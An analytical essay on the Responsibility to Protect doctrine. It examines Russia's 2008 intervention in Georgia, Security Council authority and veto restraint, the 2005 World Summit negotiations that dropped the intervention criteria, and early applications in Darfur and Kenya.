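On the night of 7 August 2008 Georgian forces shelled Tskhinvali, the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and Russia responded by invading Georgia. Iliopoulos (2009), in *EU Report Targets Both Sides in Georgia-Russia Conflict*, puts the deaths in the five-day war at 850 or more. Russian leaders accused Georgia of genocide, and the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the BBC that Russian law made it "absolutely unavoidable to us to exercise responsibility to protect". He said that people at the UN used the term about Africa, but "this is next door".

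Lavrov was talking mainly about Russian citizens, and the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Georgia-Russia Crisis and the Responsibility to Protect* pointed out on 19 August 2008 that rescuing nationals abroad is a matter of self-defence, not R2P. The charge of genocide would have been a proper ground for invoking R2P, but it was not refuted until September 2009, when a fact-finding mission that the European Union had appointed in December 2008 published its report, the *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia*. Swissinfo's *Report says no side blameless in South Ossetia* quotes the mission's finding that the allegations were "neither founded in law nor substantiated by factual evidence".

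It was less clear whether Russia had met the last resort criterion. According to *Russia and the 'Responsibility to Protect'* (Evans, 2008), Russia urged the Security Council on 7 August to call for a ceasefire, but the Council did nothing because its members disagreed over whether to mention Georgia's territorial integrity. Evans thought a little flexibility on all sides could have resolved this. He also suspected that Russia wanted to control the breakaway regions and keep Georgia out of NATO, but at the time he could only call the humanitarian motive "highly questionable".

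The criterion of proportional means exposed the weakness of Russia's claim fastest, because anyone could check on a map where Russia had attacked. Russia sent in about 20,000 troops and 100 tanks, blockaded the Black Sea coast and bombed Gori, Poti and an aviation plant in Tbilisi, all outside South Ossetia. Within two weeks of the first shelling, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect had concluded that the operation went well beyond what the South Ossetians' physical safety required. The EU mission later reached a similar view under the law of self-defence, finding that much of the Russian action "went far beyond the reasonable limits of defence" (quoted by Swissinfo). Petro (2009), in *The Legal Case for Russian Intervention in Georgia*, defended the intervention on legal grounds but granted that a full explanation would also have to cover Russia's ambitions in the Caucasus.

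Russia later recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, the other breakaway region, as independent states. This doesn't prove what its leaders intended on 8 August, but changing borders was a purpose the Commission had expressly ruled out. Russia also had no Security Council resolution, and Evans recalled that Moscow had complained "long and hard" when the United States acted without one over Kosovo.

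## Right authority: who decides, and what follows if the Security Council does not act

A government that wants to intervene will usually find that its own plan passes the other five tests, so the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty also had to say whose judgement counts. Under Chapter 6 of its report, states go first to the Security Council. If the Council refuses or stalls, they may take the case to the General Assembly, or a regional organisation may act and seek approval afterwards. The Commission called the Council the "first port of call" and asked whether it should also be the last, but never fully answered that question.

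### The Security Council

The Commission was "in absolutely no doubt" that no body was better placed than the Security Council to decide on intervention, and reported that most of the people it consulted agreed. States in favour of an intervention can formally request authorisation, the Council can take up the matter itself, or the Secretary-General can raise it under Article 99. The Council should respond "promptly" to allegations of large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing and seek adequate verification of the facts.

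Council authorisation settles the legal question for practical purposes. The Commission observed that states have almost always accepted it as making an action lawful, even in Somalia, where the danger to other countries was less evident. No court can overrule the Council, because the Charter provides no judicial review of its decisions, although the International Court of Justice affirmed in 1998, in a case about the Lockerbie airliner bombing, that the Charter binds the Council.

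The Council could lawfully authorise a war that fails the other five tests or refuse one that meets them all, so those tests are advisory. The Commission thought a customary rule based on the responsibility to protect might eventually emerge, but that it would be "quite premature" to claim one already existed.

The Commission also did not define "promptly", or the "reasonable time" after which states may look elsewhere. The genocide in Rwanda lasted about a hundred days. At that pace, a Council that spent four weeks verifying the facts would be fast by diplomatic standards but still too late for a great many people. With a fixed deadline, states would at least have known when the Council had failed.

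### The General Assembly

The Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution in November 1950, during the Korean war, to get around a deadlocked Council. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the referral because it counts as procedural. In 1956, Britain and France voted against referring their own attack on Egypt, but the referral passed. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session without the Council. An emergency session must open within 24 hours of a request and skips the usual committee stage, but its recommendations need two-thirds of the members present and voting.

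Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts eight referrals by the Council, the latest over Ukraine in February 2022, and five sessions that the Assembly itself called.

The Assembly can recommend action but cannot order it. The Commission thought an overwhelming vote would still give an intervention "a high degree of legitimacy". Lawyers disagree about whether it would also make the intervention lawful. Some of those cited by Security Council Report hold that the Assembly may recommend defending a country under attack, which the Charter allows anyway, but may not recommend anything that breaks the ban on force. One of them, Larry Johnson, reads a 2004 opinion of the International Court of Justice as reserving coercive action for the Council.

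The wording of the 1950 resolution creates another problem, which the Commission did not discuss. The drafters were thinking of invasions, and they mentioned armed force only for "a breach of the peace or act of aggression", leaving out threats to the peace. But when the Council has acted on killing inside one country, it has usually called the situation a threat to the peace.

There are also few precedents. The Assembly has recommended force under this procedure only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN action in Korea. Scholars disagree about whether it was merely confirming what the Council had already decided. The Commission also cited Egypt in 1956, but the troops sent there were peacekeepers whom Egypt had agreed to admit.

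The Commission admitted that the General Assembly was unlikely to reach the two-thirds majority required under the Uniting for Peace procedure in most cases where the Security Council had no majority or faced a veto, although Kosovo and Rwanda "might just conceivably" have been exceptions. It valued the procedure mostly as a way to put pressure on the Council.

In practice the Assembly has done more after vetoes with measures short of force, though none of the following would stop a massacre already under way. In 2016 it set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. In 2022 it recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, which the Council of Europe created six months later. When a Russian veto ended the UN's 35-year-old mission in Western Sahara in October 2026, Gaston argued in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could use its own powers to preserve critical functions such as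 monitoring.

### Regional organisations and approval after the event

A regional organisation may act within its own area. Neighbouring states tend to understand a conflict better than distant ones, and they have to deal with the refugees and rebels who cross the border. But they are often reluctant to intervene because, as the Commission put it, "today's intervener could become the object of tomorrow's intervention".

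The Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. The Commission accepted that, strictly read, this means prior authorisation. But it noted that the Council had approved West African interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone after the event, and thought there might be "certain leeway" for this in future.

States that intervene first and seek Security Council approval afterwards start without legal cover. They get it only if nine Council members agree and no permanent member objects, so seeking approval later only postpones the veto problem. These states hope that governments will find it harder to condemn a force that has stopped a massacre than to reject a proposal to send one. But legality then depends partly on whether the intervention succeeds, and no government can know when it sends troops whether the Council will eventually approve.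 The Commission wanted criteria that states could apply before a war, and retrospective approval works against that.

African states have gone further by consenting to intervention in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. A member government would find it hard to argue that this rule was imposed on it. However, the UN Charter overrides other treaties, so enforcement action would still need the Security Council's authorization.

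### Acting with no authorisation

The Commission's report says it would be "impossible to find consensus" around any proposals that accepted the validity of an intervention without approval from the Security Council or the General Assembly, so the commissioners didn't endorse any such proposal. They asked which would do more harm to international order, bypassing the Council or letting it stand by while people are slaughtered. They didn't answer the question, but they gave the Council two warnings.

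The Commission warned of two risks if the Security Council fails to act in a "conscience-shocking situation". The first is that concerned states may act by themselves, which it is unrealistic to expect them to rule out, and may do so for the wrong reasons or without the proper precautions. The second is that a coalition might respect all the criteria, succeed, and be seen by the world to have succeeded, which could do lasting damage to the UN's stature and credibility.

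The Commission in effect predicted unauthorised interventions without permitting them. This ambiguity was probably deliberate, and it has some merit. Open endorsement would have given any government with a grievance against its neighbour an excuse to intervene, while under a flat prohibition the permanent five would have known that they could obstruct action without consequence. But the warnings only put pressure on members who care about the Council's standing, and give no reason to yield to a permanent member that would rather see the Council discredited than an ally attacked.

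The ambiguity also leaves open Annan's question about whether a coalition ready to defend the Tutsi should have stood aside. The 2001 report says that states might act without the Council's authorization, but not whether they should.

### Kosovo

NATO's 1999 campaign came before the Commission's procedure, but it is the obvious case to test the procedure against. NATO governments did not seek the Council's authorisation because they expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it. Nobody obtained a recommendation from the Assembly. The operation also fell outside the regional route, because Yugoslavia was not a NATO member and lay outside the alliance's area. NATO replied that the conflict could have spilled over its members' borders, which explains its interest but doesn't change this. According to the Commission, most of the governments involved acknowledged that the operation was highly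 exceptional and said they would have much preferred endorsement from the Council or, failing that, the Assembly.

The Council did not condemn the war, though. Two days after the bombing began, it voted twelve to three against a Russian-backed draft that demanded an end to the bombing. In June 1999, after the bombing stopped, it authorised an international security force for Kosovo. Refusing to condemn a war is not the same as authorising it, and the June resolution dealt with what should happen next, although one could read both votes as approval after the event. The Commission wrote only that retrospective authorisation "might conceivably have been obtained", so it evidently did not think that NATO had received it.

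The best-known verdict came in 2000 from a separate panel, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the former Swedish minister Carl Tham. The panel found the war illegal because the Council had not approved it beforehand, but legitimate because diplomatic options had been exhausted and the campaign had freed most of Kosovo's population from a long period of oppression.

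This formula usefully leaves the law unchanged. The panel did not have to invent a humanitarian exception that the Charter does not contain, or claim that NATO should have done nothing. But while the Charter empowers the Council to authorise force, no institution has a comparable power to declare a war legitimate. The panel also based its judgement partly on the outcome, which nobody knew in March 1999.

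Many people rejected the second half of the verdict or feared what others would do with it. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* records that many criticised the Kosovo intervention as a violation of the ban on force. The Commission warned that states that evade the UN's authority in one case risk weakening it in general. It also thought that permanent members who insist on keeping their own veto have a weak claim to ignore another member's. It did not name any states, but the United States, Britain and France had done this over Kosovo.

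NATO governments could answer that their intervention in Kosovo was exceptional and set no precedent, but they could not control how others would use it. When Russia invaded Georgia nine years later, also without a Council resolution, it was awkward for NATO governments to object on procedural grounds because they had acted without one in Kosovo. Russia might well have invaded even if NATO had not intervened in Kosovo.

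Waiting for the Council could also have allowed serious harm, if the campaign's defenders were right about what it prevented. "Illegal but legitimate" is a defensible judgement of one war, but it is much less useful as a rule because any government can say the same of its own war.

### Attempts to restrain the veto

Fewer of these difficulties would arise if the permanent five used their vetoes less. The Commission took up a code of conduct suggested by an unnamed senior representative of one of the five. Under this code, a permanent member would not block a resolution that otherwise had majority support and was needed to stop or avert a humanitarian crisis, where its vital national interests "were not claimed to be involved". This exception is very wide, since a member need only claim such an interest. Security Council Report traces the idea of veto restraint to planners in the French foreign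 ministry, who started work on it in late 1999 because of Kosovo, so the representative may well have been French.

States left a call for restraint in using the veto out of the 2005 Summit text, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States. In 2012 five small countries, including Liechtenstein and Singapore, proposed a draft General Assembly resolution calling on the Security Council's five permanent members not to veto action against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The permanent members strongly opposed it, the UN's chief lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority, and the sponsors withdrew it.

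Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015. The French-Mexican declaration supports a "collective and voluntary agreement" among the permanent five to refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocities. A code of conduct from the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group, which now has 27 member states, covers elected as well as permanent members of the Council. As worded in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action* (2015), supporters promise "not to vote against a credible draft resolution" on timely and decisive action to end or prevent genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

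That promise makes no exception for vital interests, but the word "credible" leaves room for one because each member judges for itself whether a draft is credible. According to Security Council Report, Britain made the word's inclusion a condition of its support. France has considered having the Secretary-General refer mass atrocities to the Council, either independently or at the request of the UN's human rights chief or of fifty states. Such referrals would have made it harder for a permanent member to deny that the pledge applied, but the declaration does not include them.

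In March 2026, 107 UN member states supported the French-Mexican declaration. The ACT code had 130, plus the Holy See and Palestine as observers. Support for the code has grown slowly. ACT's *List of Supporters of the Code of Conduct* (2022) had 123 names that June, and ACT's 2024 list had 130 in January. Among the permanent five, France supports both pledges, Britain supports only the ACT code, and China, Russia and the United States support neither. France and Britain last cast a veto in December 1989, over the American invasion of Panama, so joining required little change in how they vote.

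From January 2027, ten of the Council's fifteen members will be signatories of the ACT code. France and Britain have signed, and the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *2026-2027 UN Security Council Elections and the Responsibility to Protect* reports that all five states that joined the Council in January 2026 had too. The Centre's *2027-2028 UN Security Council Elections and the Responsibility to Protect* lists three more signatories among the members arriving in January 2027. A resolution needs nine votes, but the signatories have promised only not to vote against one, so they can abstain without breaking that promise. Any of the three permanent members that have not signed can also veto a resolution that all ten support.

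General Assembly resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein led, requires the Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the matter. The Assembly adopted it in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and 83 states sponsored it, including the United States, Britain and France. The member that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain its veto, but through 2025 every member that cast one chose to speak. The resolution covers all vetoes, so nobody has to decide first whether a case involves atrocities.

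### Whether vetoes have declined

Permanent members have used the veto more often since 2015. Security Council Report counts 30 vetoed drafts in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 37 in the following ten, so the yearly rate roughly tripled. The seven in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986. The count for atrocity cases depends on which crises are included, but 14 of the 37 drafts concerned the war in Syria, and several others concerned Gaza. On these numbers, the 2015 pledges have not reduced vetoes in atrocity cases, where they were supposed to matter most.

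Permanent members had vetoed three draft resolutions in 2026 by early December. China and Russia vetoed one on a panel of experts for sanctions on Iran and another on security in the Strait of Hormuz, which eleven members had supported, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026). Russia vetoed the third, on Western Sahara. None of the three was mainly about stopping atrocities, so the lower total doesn't show that the pledges have begun to work.

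Veto counts are an imperfect measure because drafts threatened with a veto often never reach a vote, and because sponsors sometimes force votes they expect to lose. Russia told the Assembly in 2022 that vetoes often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council" and a wish to make an opponent look bad. That claim was self-serving but may be partly true, and the guarantee of a debate gives sponsors one more reason to force a vote. Some of the increase could therefore come from a change in tactics, though it still isn't evidence of restraint.

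The debates have made the vetoing states answer publicly for their vetoes. Denmark suggested that pressure from elected members may have helped restore a cross-border aid operation in Syria after a Russian veto in July 2022. But Security Council Report concludes that resolution 76/262 has not curtailed the veto. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that after the Iran vote, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said the procedure "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council.

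Russia rejects the premise that the veto needs fixing. РАПСИ's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the view of Anna Yevstigneeva, the country's deputy UN ambassador. She says the UN's founders meant the veto to ensure that the Council takes account of the permanent members' positions, and that it has helped to prevent new global threats. There is a serious argument for the veto, since a Council that could vote for war against a great power might start one, and the Commission's own test of reasonable prospects would rule out most such wars. But that argument doesn't justify vetoing a rescue in a country that no great power would fight over, which is the kind of case the Commission's code was meant for.

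Some lawyers want to replace the voluntary pledges with law. Jennifer Trahan argues that vetoing action against atrocity crimes already violates international law, and has suggested that the Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Slovenia's president called for such a request in September 2025. Other lawyers doubt that states have any legal obligation not to use the veto in these cases, and an advisory opinion would not bind the permanent five.

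## What the 2005 World Summit kept and dropped

The Commission could propose its six tests but had no power to adopt them. Over the next four years, two UN reports kept most of the tests, but the 191 governments that then negotiated over them kept very few.

### The High-level Panel's five criteria

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 deeply divided the UN's members. That September, Annan warned the General Assembly that states which reserved a right to act alone or in ad hoc coalitions posed "a fundamental challenge" to the principles on which world peace had rested since 1945. Evans recalls in *When is it right to fight?* (2004) that the same concern led Annan to appoint a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change. Anand Panyarachun, a former prime minister of Thailand, chaired the panel, whose sixteen members included Evans himself, the British diplomat David Hannay, and former foreign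 ministers of Russia and China.

The Panel's report, *A More Secure World*, which the United Nations published in December 2004, asked the Security Council to address five "criteria of legitimacy" whenever it considered authorising force:

- Seriousness of threat asks whether the harm to a state or to people is clear and serious enough to justify force. For threats inside a country, this means genocide and other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing or serious violations of humanitarian law, "actual or imminently apprehended".
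- Proper purpose asks whether the main aim is to halt or avert that threat, whatever other motives are involved.
- Last resort is the Commission's test, unchanged.
- Proportional means is also unchanged.
- Balance of consequences is the Commission's reasonable prospects test under a new name, including the comparison with doing nothing.

The Panel's main change was to apply the list much more widely. The Commission wrote its tests for rescuing people inside another state, while the Panel's criteria cover any use of force the Council might approve, including force against a state that threatens its neighbours. The Panel also left natural catastrophes out of its grounds for force and added the word "imminently" to the Commission's "actual or apprehended".

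The Panel left right authority out of its five criteria because it wrote them for the Security Council to apply. It wanted to make the Council work better rather than "find alternatives" to it. Pollentine's doctoral thesis, *Constructing the Responsibility to Protect* (2012), which is based on interviews with negotiators and on British government papers, points out that the Commission had at least considered such alternatives.

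The Panel did not expect the criteria to produce agreed conclusions with "push-button predictability", but thought they might make consensus in the Council more likely and give states less reason to bypass it. The criteria addressed whether force was wise and right, while its legality remained a matter for the Charter. The Panel wanted both the Council and the General Assembly to adopt them in declaratory resolutions, and it separately asked the permanent five to pledge not to use the veto in cases of genocide and large-scale human rights abuses. Hannay told Pollentine that he had been "dubious" about the criteria at first, and that even after he came to support them he considered them a "long shot".

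### Annan moves R2P away from the use of force

In March 2005, Annan took up the criteria in his reform programme, *In Larger Freedom* (United Nations, 2005). He recommended that the Council adopt a resolution setting out principles for the use of force and "expressing its intention to be guided by them". His list follows the Panel's five, but for the last he asked only for a reasonable chance of success and left out the comparison with doing nothing. He also dropped the proposed veto pledge.

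Annan also separated R2P from the use of force. The Panel had dealt with them together, while Annan placed R2P in a chapter on human dignity and the rule of law and left the principles in the chapter on security. According to Pollentine, Annan's staff hoped this would make the passage on force less offensive to some governments. They also needed material for a new human rights section. Annan still linked the two with a cross-reference, asking the Council to follow the principles when it acted on R2P.

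The Summit drafts kept the criteria and the Responsibility to Protect (R2P) in separate sections but dropped the cross-reference between them, so governments were able to delete the criteria without reopening the paragraphs on R2P.

### The criteria shrink from draft to draft

Jean Ping, the President of the General Assembly, oversaw the Summit negotiations. At first a group of ambassadors consulted others and helped Ping's office prepare drafts for all governments to consider. Every government had to accept the whole document, which also dealt with aid, terrorism, disarmament and the reform of the UN itself.

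Pollentine compares the successive drafts. The earliest, dated 3 June, has the strongest wording on criteria. In it, states recognised "the need to continue discussing principles for the use of force" and said the Council should include such principles among the factors it considered. No draft listed the principles themselves. The 22 July draft dropped the clause about the Council and kept only the promise of further discussion, which the August drafts repeated with small changes. By 6 September the whole sentence was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. It was still in brackets on 12 September and had been removed by the next day.

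The proposal on the veto stayed in the text for even less time. It was absent from the June and July drafts, and appeared on 5 August as an invitation to the permanent five to refrain from vetoes in cases of atrocity crimes. It was included because one government, probably Switzerland, Peru or Costa Rica, had asked for it. American and British diplomats had already told Allan Rock, Canada's ambassador and the leading advocate of R2P in the talks, that the idea was "not going to happen". The proposal was bracketed on 6 September and removed by 12 September.

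### Who opposed criteria, and why

In January 2005, Rock sorted the likely opponents into three groups. Some governments feared being the next target of an intervention. Others were well governed and well meaning, but did not want a few powerful states in New York to decide whom to invade. The permanent five disliked any conditions on what Rock called "an unfettered discretion to decide what to do and when".

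The United States and China opposed criteria most openly. Both argued that nobody could write useful rules before a particular case arose, and China called it "unrealistic and hugely controversial" to try. The United States would not accept a constraint on its freedom to act, while China worried that a government might declare that its case met every criterion and go to war without the Council's approval.

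Russia said it supported the Panel's criteria on the whole, provided that they did not limit the Council's ability to decide. Pollentine doubts that this support was real, since Russia could expect others to block the criteria. Britain and France were more flexible. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than a hundred mostly developing countries, opposed even the July promise to continue the discussion. Canada said R2P needed guidelines to be effective, but did not use much of its influence to promote them. John Dauth, the Australian ambassador who helped run the talks, thought that from "day one" criteria had not been a serious proposition.

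A list of criteria restrains the Council if the Council must find that a case meets every test before it authorises force, but it gives any government a ready-made justification if governments may make that finding for themselves. The Panel intended the criteria to restrain the Council and expressly hoped to discourage states from acting alone. But a declaratory resolution could not have stopped a government from quoting the criteria after the Council had turned it down, so China's fear was reasonable. The American objection is less convincing on the merits, because the criteria were guidelines that would have left the veto untouched and mainly obliged the Council's members to explain themselves.

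### Bolton's amendments and the final text

John Bolton, the new American ambassador, circulated about 700 proposed changes to the draft on 17 August. Many delegations saw this as an attempt to wreck the talks. By the end of the month Ping had moved the seven most disputed subjects, R2P among them, to a core group of about thirty ambassadors, who bargained over the text line by line.

In his letter of 30 August setting out the American position on R2P, Bolton insisted that the commitment must not be a legal one and that other states' responsibility differed in character from a government's responsibility to its own people. The final text came close to what he wanted on these points, although many other governments wanted the same. He also asked, unsuccessfully, for the text to leave open the possibility of action without the Council's authorisation, to mention "other large-scale atrocities",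 and to omit the prevention of incitement, which raised free speech problems under the US Constitution.

Alex Bellamy, in a 2009 book on R2P, argued that Bolton's intervention had destroyed an existing consensus and "declared open season for other spoilers" to reopen what states had settled. Dauth had complained at the time that everyone was trying to reopen issues. Pollentine rejects Bellamy's account, arguing that the August draft only looked like an agreement, because developing countries as well as the United States felt that the drafters were not listening to them. He thinks line-by-line bargaining was inevitable and Bolton merely started it.

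There seems to have been no consensus on R2P for Bolton to break when he circulated his amendments on 17 August. On 5 August the officials running the talks called the draft a work in progress and said that defining R2P was proving a challenge. On 10 August the British Foreign Office, which strongly supported R2P, objected internally to the new wording on the veto and to the word "obligation". Pollentine emphasises a British diplomatic message reporting that the "real negotiations among key players start now", but it dates from 22 August and so is not evidence of the position before the amendments. The criteria had in any case been fading since July.

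The last serious threat to R2P came from India. On 12 September its ambassador, Nirupam Sen, objected to the name "responsibility to protect". Canada offered several other headings, and Sen replied that his instructions from Delhi were strict. British diplomats made enquiries and found them less strict than he had said. Overnight, UN officials removed the remaining brackets and cut whatever governments still could not accept, including the entire section on disarmament, but they kept the R2P heading. On 13 September Annan and Ping presented the clean text to governments to accept or reject as a whole. About 150 leaders were arriving for the Summit, and no government was willing to block the whole document. The leaders adopted it on 16 September, though Cuba and Venezuela recorded reservations.

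### What states agreed to

In paragraph 138 of the Summit text, each state accepted a responsibility to protect its own population from four atrocity crimes (genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing) and to prevent these crimes. States promised to "act in accordance with" that responsibility, which is the firmest commitment in the text.

Paragraph 139 sets out weaker commitments for the international community. It has a responsibility to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means "to help to protect" people. On coercion, states declared only that they "are prepared to take collective action". The August draft had included a "shared responsibility" to take such action, but the negotiators removed it. The text omits the Commission's central idea that other states take on the responsibility to protect when a government fails.

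The list of four crimes appears once in the June draft and six times in the final version, because nervous governments wanted its limits to be clear. Sulyok notes in *Understanding the Responsibility to Protect* that three of the four are well-defined crimes in international law. Ethnic cleansing has no separate legal definition, although acts of it may amount to one of the other three. Supporters of R2P wanted the term included because of the UN's recent history.

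The 2005 World Summit text omits the words "large scale". A single soldier can commit a war crime, whereas a crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack. The United States asked unsuccessfully for wording to exclude small-scale war crimes, so governments must rely on the rest of the sentence to exclude minor cases.

Under the 2005 World Summit Outcome, collective action becomes possible when peaceful means are inadequate and "national authorities are manifestly failing" to protect people. Earlier drafts had used the Commission's phrase "unwilling or unable", but the negotiators wanted a higher threshold based on evidence of what was happening instead of guesses about a government's motives. They did not say who decides whether a failure is manifest, and in practice the Security Council will.

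The present tense also makes anticipatory action harder to justify. A government that is arming militias for a massacre is arguably failing already, but its allies can answer that nobody has died. The Commission explicitly addressed this situation, but the Summit text does not mention it.

Sulyok also objects that this sentence sets one threshold for all coercive measures, from a travel ban to an invasion, whereas the Commission had set a lower one for sanctions. Collective action includes asset freezes, travel bans and embargoes, which are peaceful in that, like diplomacy, they involve no armed force. Read literally, the threshold is too strict for sanctions and includes no conditions specific to war.

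The Security Council will consider collective action "on a case-by-case basis", so it has no obligation to act even when a state manifestly fails to prevent genocide. China pressed hardest for the phrase, but Britain and the United States also wanted to rule out any duty to intervene. The phrase is hard to reconcile with pre-agreed criteria, because the five permanent members kept the right to decide afresh each time.

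At the summit, states promised to act only "through the Security Council". In the relevant paragraph of the summit's text, the General Assembly's only role is to continue discussing R2P, and regional organisations appear as partners. The African Union had proposed in March 2005 that regional organisations might sometimes act first and seek approval afterwards, but the final text left this out. Britain considered adding "wherever possible" to the reference to the Council, but gave up because China and Russia would never have agreed.

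Lawyers have disagreed about whether this wording rules out intervention without the Council's approval, as in Kosovo. In Opinio Juris' *R2P in the UN 2005 Reform Summit Document*, Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor who had followed the talks closely, reports that many skilled lawyers read the reference to the Council as a recommended route rather than the only one. He thinks most governments believed they were ruling out such intervention, and calls the paragraph "a carefully crafted set of limitations". Anderson himself favours allowing force without the Council's approval, so he had no motive to read the text this way, and the failure of British and American attempts to keep that option in the text supports his reading. British officials nevertheless told Pollentine that humanitarian intervention remained available to them as a separate policy, outside R2P.

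### Legal force

The Summit text is part of a General Assembly resolution and is not legally binding. The United Nations describes the two paragraphs as "an important new political commitment" that rests on existing law. The Genocide Convention, for example, already required states to prevent and punish genocide, and those duties remain binding. Sulyok concludes that the text creates no new exception to the Charter's ban on force.

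The negotiators intended the text not to be legally binding. The British Foreign Office would consider a "moral obligation" but not a legal one, and Rock presented the text to doubters as a political declaration. The Security Council can lawfully ignore the text, just as it could have ignored the Commission's tests.

The table compares the three versions.

| Test | Commission, 2001 | High-level Panel, 2004 | Summit text, 2005 |
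|---|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, actual or apprehended | A serious threat to a state or to people; inside a country, genocide and other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing or serious violations of humanitarian law, actual or imminently apprehended | Four atrocity crimes, where national authorities "are manifestly failing" to protect people |
| Right intention | Main purpose is to halt or avert human suffering | Main purpose is to halt or avert the threat | Absent |
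| Last resort | Non-military options explored, with reasonable grounds for believing they would fail | Same test | Peaceful means are "inadequate"; the same condition covers sanctions and force |
| Proportional means | Minimum necessary scale, duration and intensity | Same test | Absent |
| Reasonable prospects | Reasonable chance of success, with results unlikely to be worse than those of inaction | Same test, called balance of consequences | Absent |
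| Right authority | Security Council first; the Assembly or regional organisations as possible fallbacks | Security Council; not one of the five criteria | Security Council, case by case, with regional organisations as partners |

### Whether the Summit gutted the idea

In *Whither the Responsibility to Protect?*, Bellamy (2006) credited the agreement to lobbying by the Commission's supporters, the backing of Annan and the Panel, a growing consensus in the African Union and the position of the United States. Each helped to win consent but also changed what R2P meant. He thought many states could sign the resulting doctrine, but that it would do little to prevent another Kosovo, where the Council was deadlocked, or another Rwanda, where governments lacked the will to act.

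Under the wording agreed in 2005, a permanent member can still veto any resolution, and no government has to vote for one or send soldiers. Pollentine calls the agreement "more cosmetic than transformational".

The usual defence is that states would not have accepted anything stronger, and the drafts also support this. The Non-Aligned Movement refused to recognise an international responsibility to protect, the permanent five refused any duty to act, and India nearly removed the name "responsibility to protect" from a text that already made these concessions. Gareth Evans, who had wanted much more, still called the paragraphs a "ray of sunshine" in a desolate week. Wording that governments have accepted also has some effect. In 2008, most governments cited the list of four crimes to reject the use of R2P over Cyclone Nargis.

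Pollentine also attributes the success to a crowded agenda. Ambassadors were so busy, especially with the struggle over new seats on the Security Council, that they gave R2P little attention and its opponents never organised properly. If that is right, the agreement is weaker evidence of what governments believed than its adoption by consensus might suggest.

This defence is convincing for the missing duty to act and the missing limits on the veto, but less so for the missing criteria. The Panel's five criteria would have obliged nobody to intervene, and the Council would have remained the only body to apply them. Canada might have lost R2P by insisting on the criteria, but nothing in the record suggests that it gave them up in exchange for anything. They failed separately from R2P, in a different part of the document, because too few governments wanted them.

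Governments agreed on which crimes could justify collective action and which body would decide, but they agreed on almost no standards for the action itself. A state that considers a proposed war too large, badly motivated or likely to fail can't cite any standard in the Summit text to support its objection.

Mark Malloch-Brown, then Annan's chief of staff, wondered whether such "stripped down" language might do R2P more harm than good, but thought even a toehold could help an idea grow. The General Assembly's promise to continue considering R2P gave it that toehold, but the matching promise to continue discussing criteria was in the sentence dropped on 13 September.

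## How the doctrine was applied from Darfur to Sudan

The war in Darfur, in western Sudan, was already in its third year when leaders adopted the Summit text in September 2005, so governments already had a case to apply it to. In that war and the crises that followed, the Commission's just cause test and the Summit's threshold were usually both met. The Security Council's responses varied much more than the results of these tests.

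### Darfur

Rebels in Darfur took up arms early in 2003. The Sudanese government answered with air raids and mounted militias, the Janjaweed, who burned villages and drove out mostly non-Arab farmers. UN officials estimated in 2008 that as many as 300,000 people had died, most from disease and hunger, and about 2.5 million had fled their homes. A UN commission of inquiry reported in January 2005 that it had found crimes against humanity and war crimes, but no government policy of genocide.

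That is arguably enough for either threshold, but the worst of the killing was over before there was any Summit text to apply. Roth's point about Iraq, that wanting to punish completed crimes does not justify a war, partly applied here too, although the attacks continued and people in the camps were still dying.

In March 2005 the Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court. On 31 August 2006 it adopted resolution 1706 by twelve votes to none, with China, Qatar and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorised up to 17,300 UN troops to take over from a weak African Union mission and to protect civilians, by force if necessary. It was the first country-specific resolution to draw on the Summit text, and it followed six months of painstaking negotiation, according to the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2016).

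The same resolution invited Sudan's consent, but Sudan refused and the troops never went. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) nevertheless lists Sudan with Somalia and Libya as an example of lawful intervention without the host's consent.

Sudan said it would accept only African Union soldiers. The Stanley Foundation's *Actualizing the Responsibility to Protect* (2008) records that conference participants cited this as an example of culpable leaders favouring a regional force because they hope it will be too weak to work. In July 2007 the Security Council unanimously approved a compromise, a joint UN and African Union force of about 20,000 soldiers, most of them African. The force took over at the end of that year, almost five years after the war began, with less than half its planned strength. Sudan could still delay its visas and equipment.

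Military intervention without the Sudanese government's consent might well have failed the reasonable prospects test, because more than two million people depended on an aid operation that the government could have shut down. No country offered to invade, so nobody had to make this argument formally.

### Kenya

Kenya's crisis was much smaller, and the response came much faster. After a disputed presidential election on 27 December 2007, police and ethnic gangs killed more than 1,100 people in two months, and hundreds of thousands fled. Kofi Annan, by then retired from the UN, arrived on 22 January to mediate for the African Union. On 28 February the two rivals signed an agreement to share power, and the killing largely stopped.

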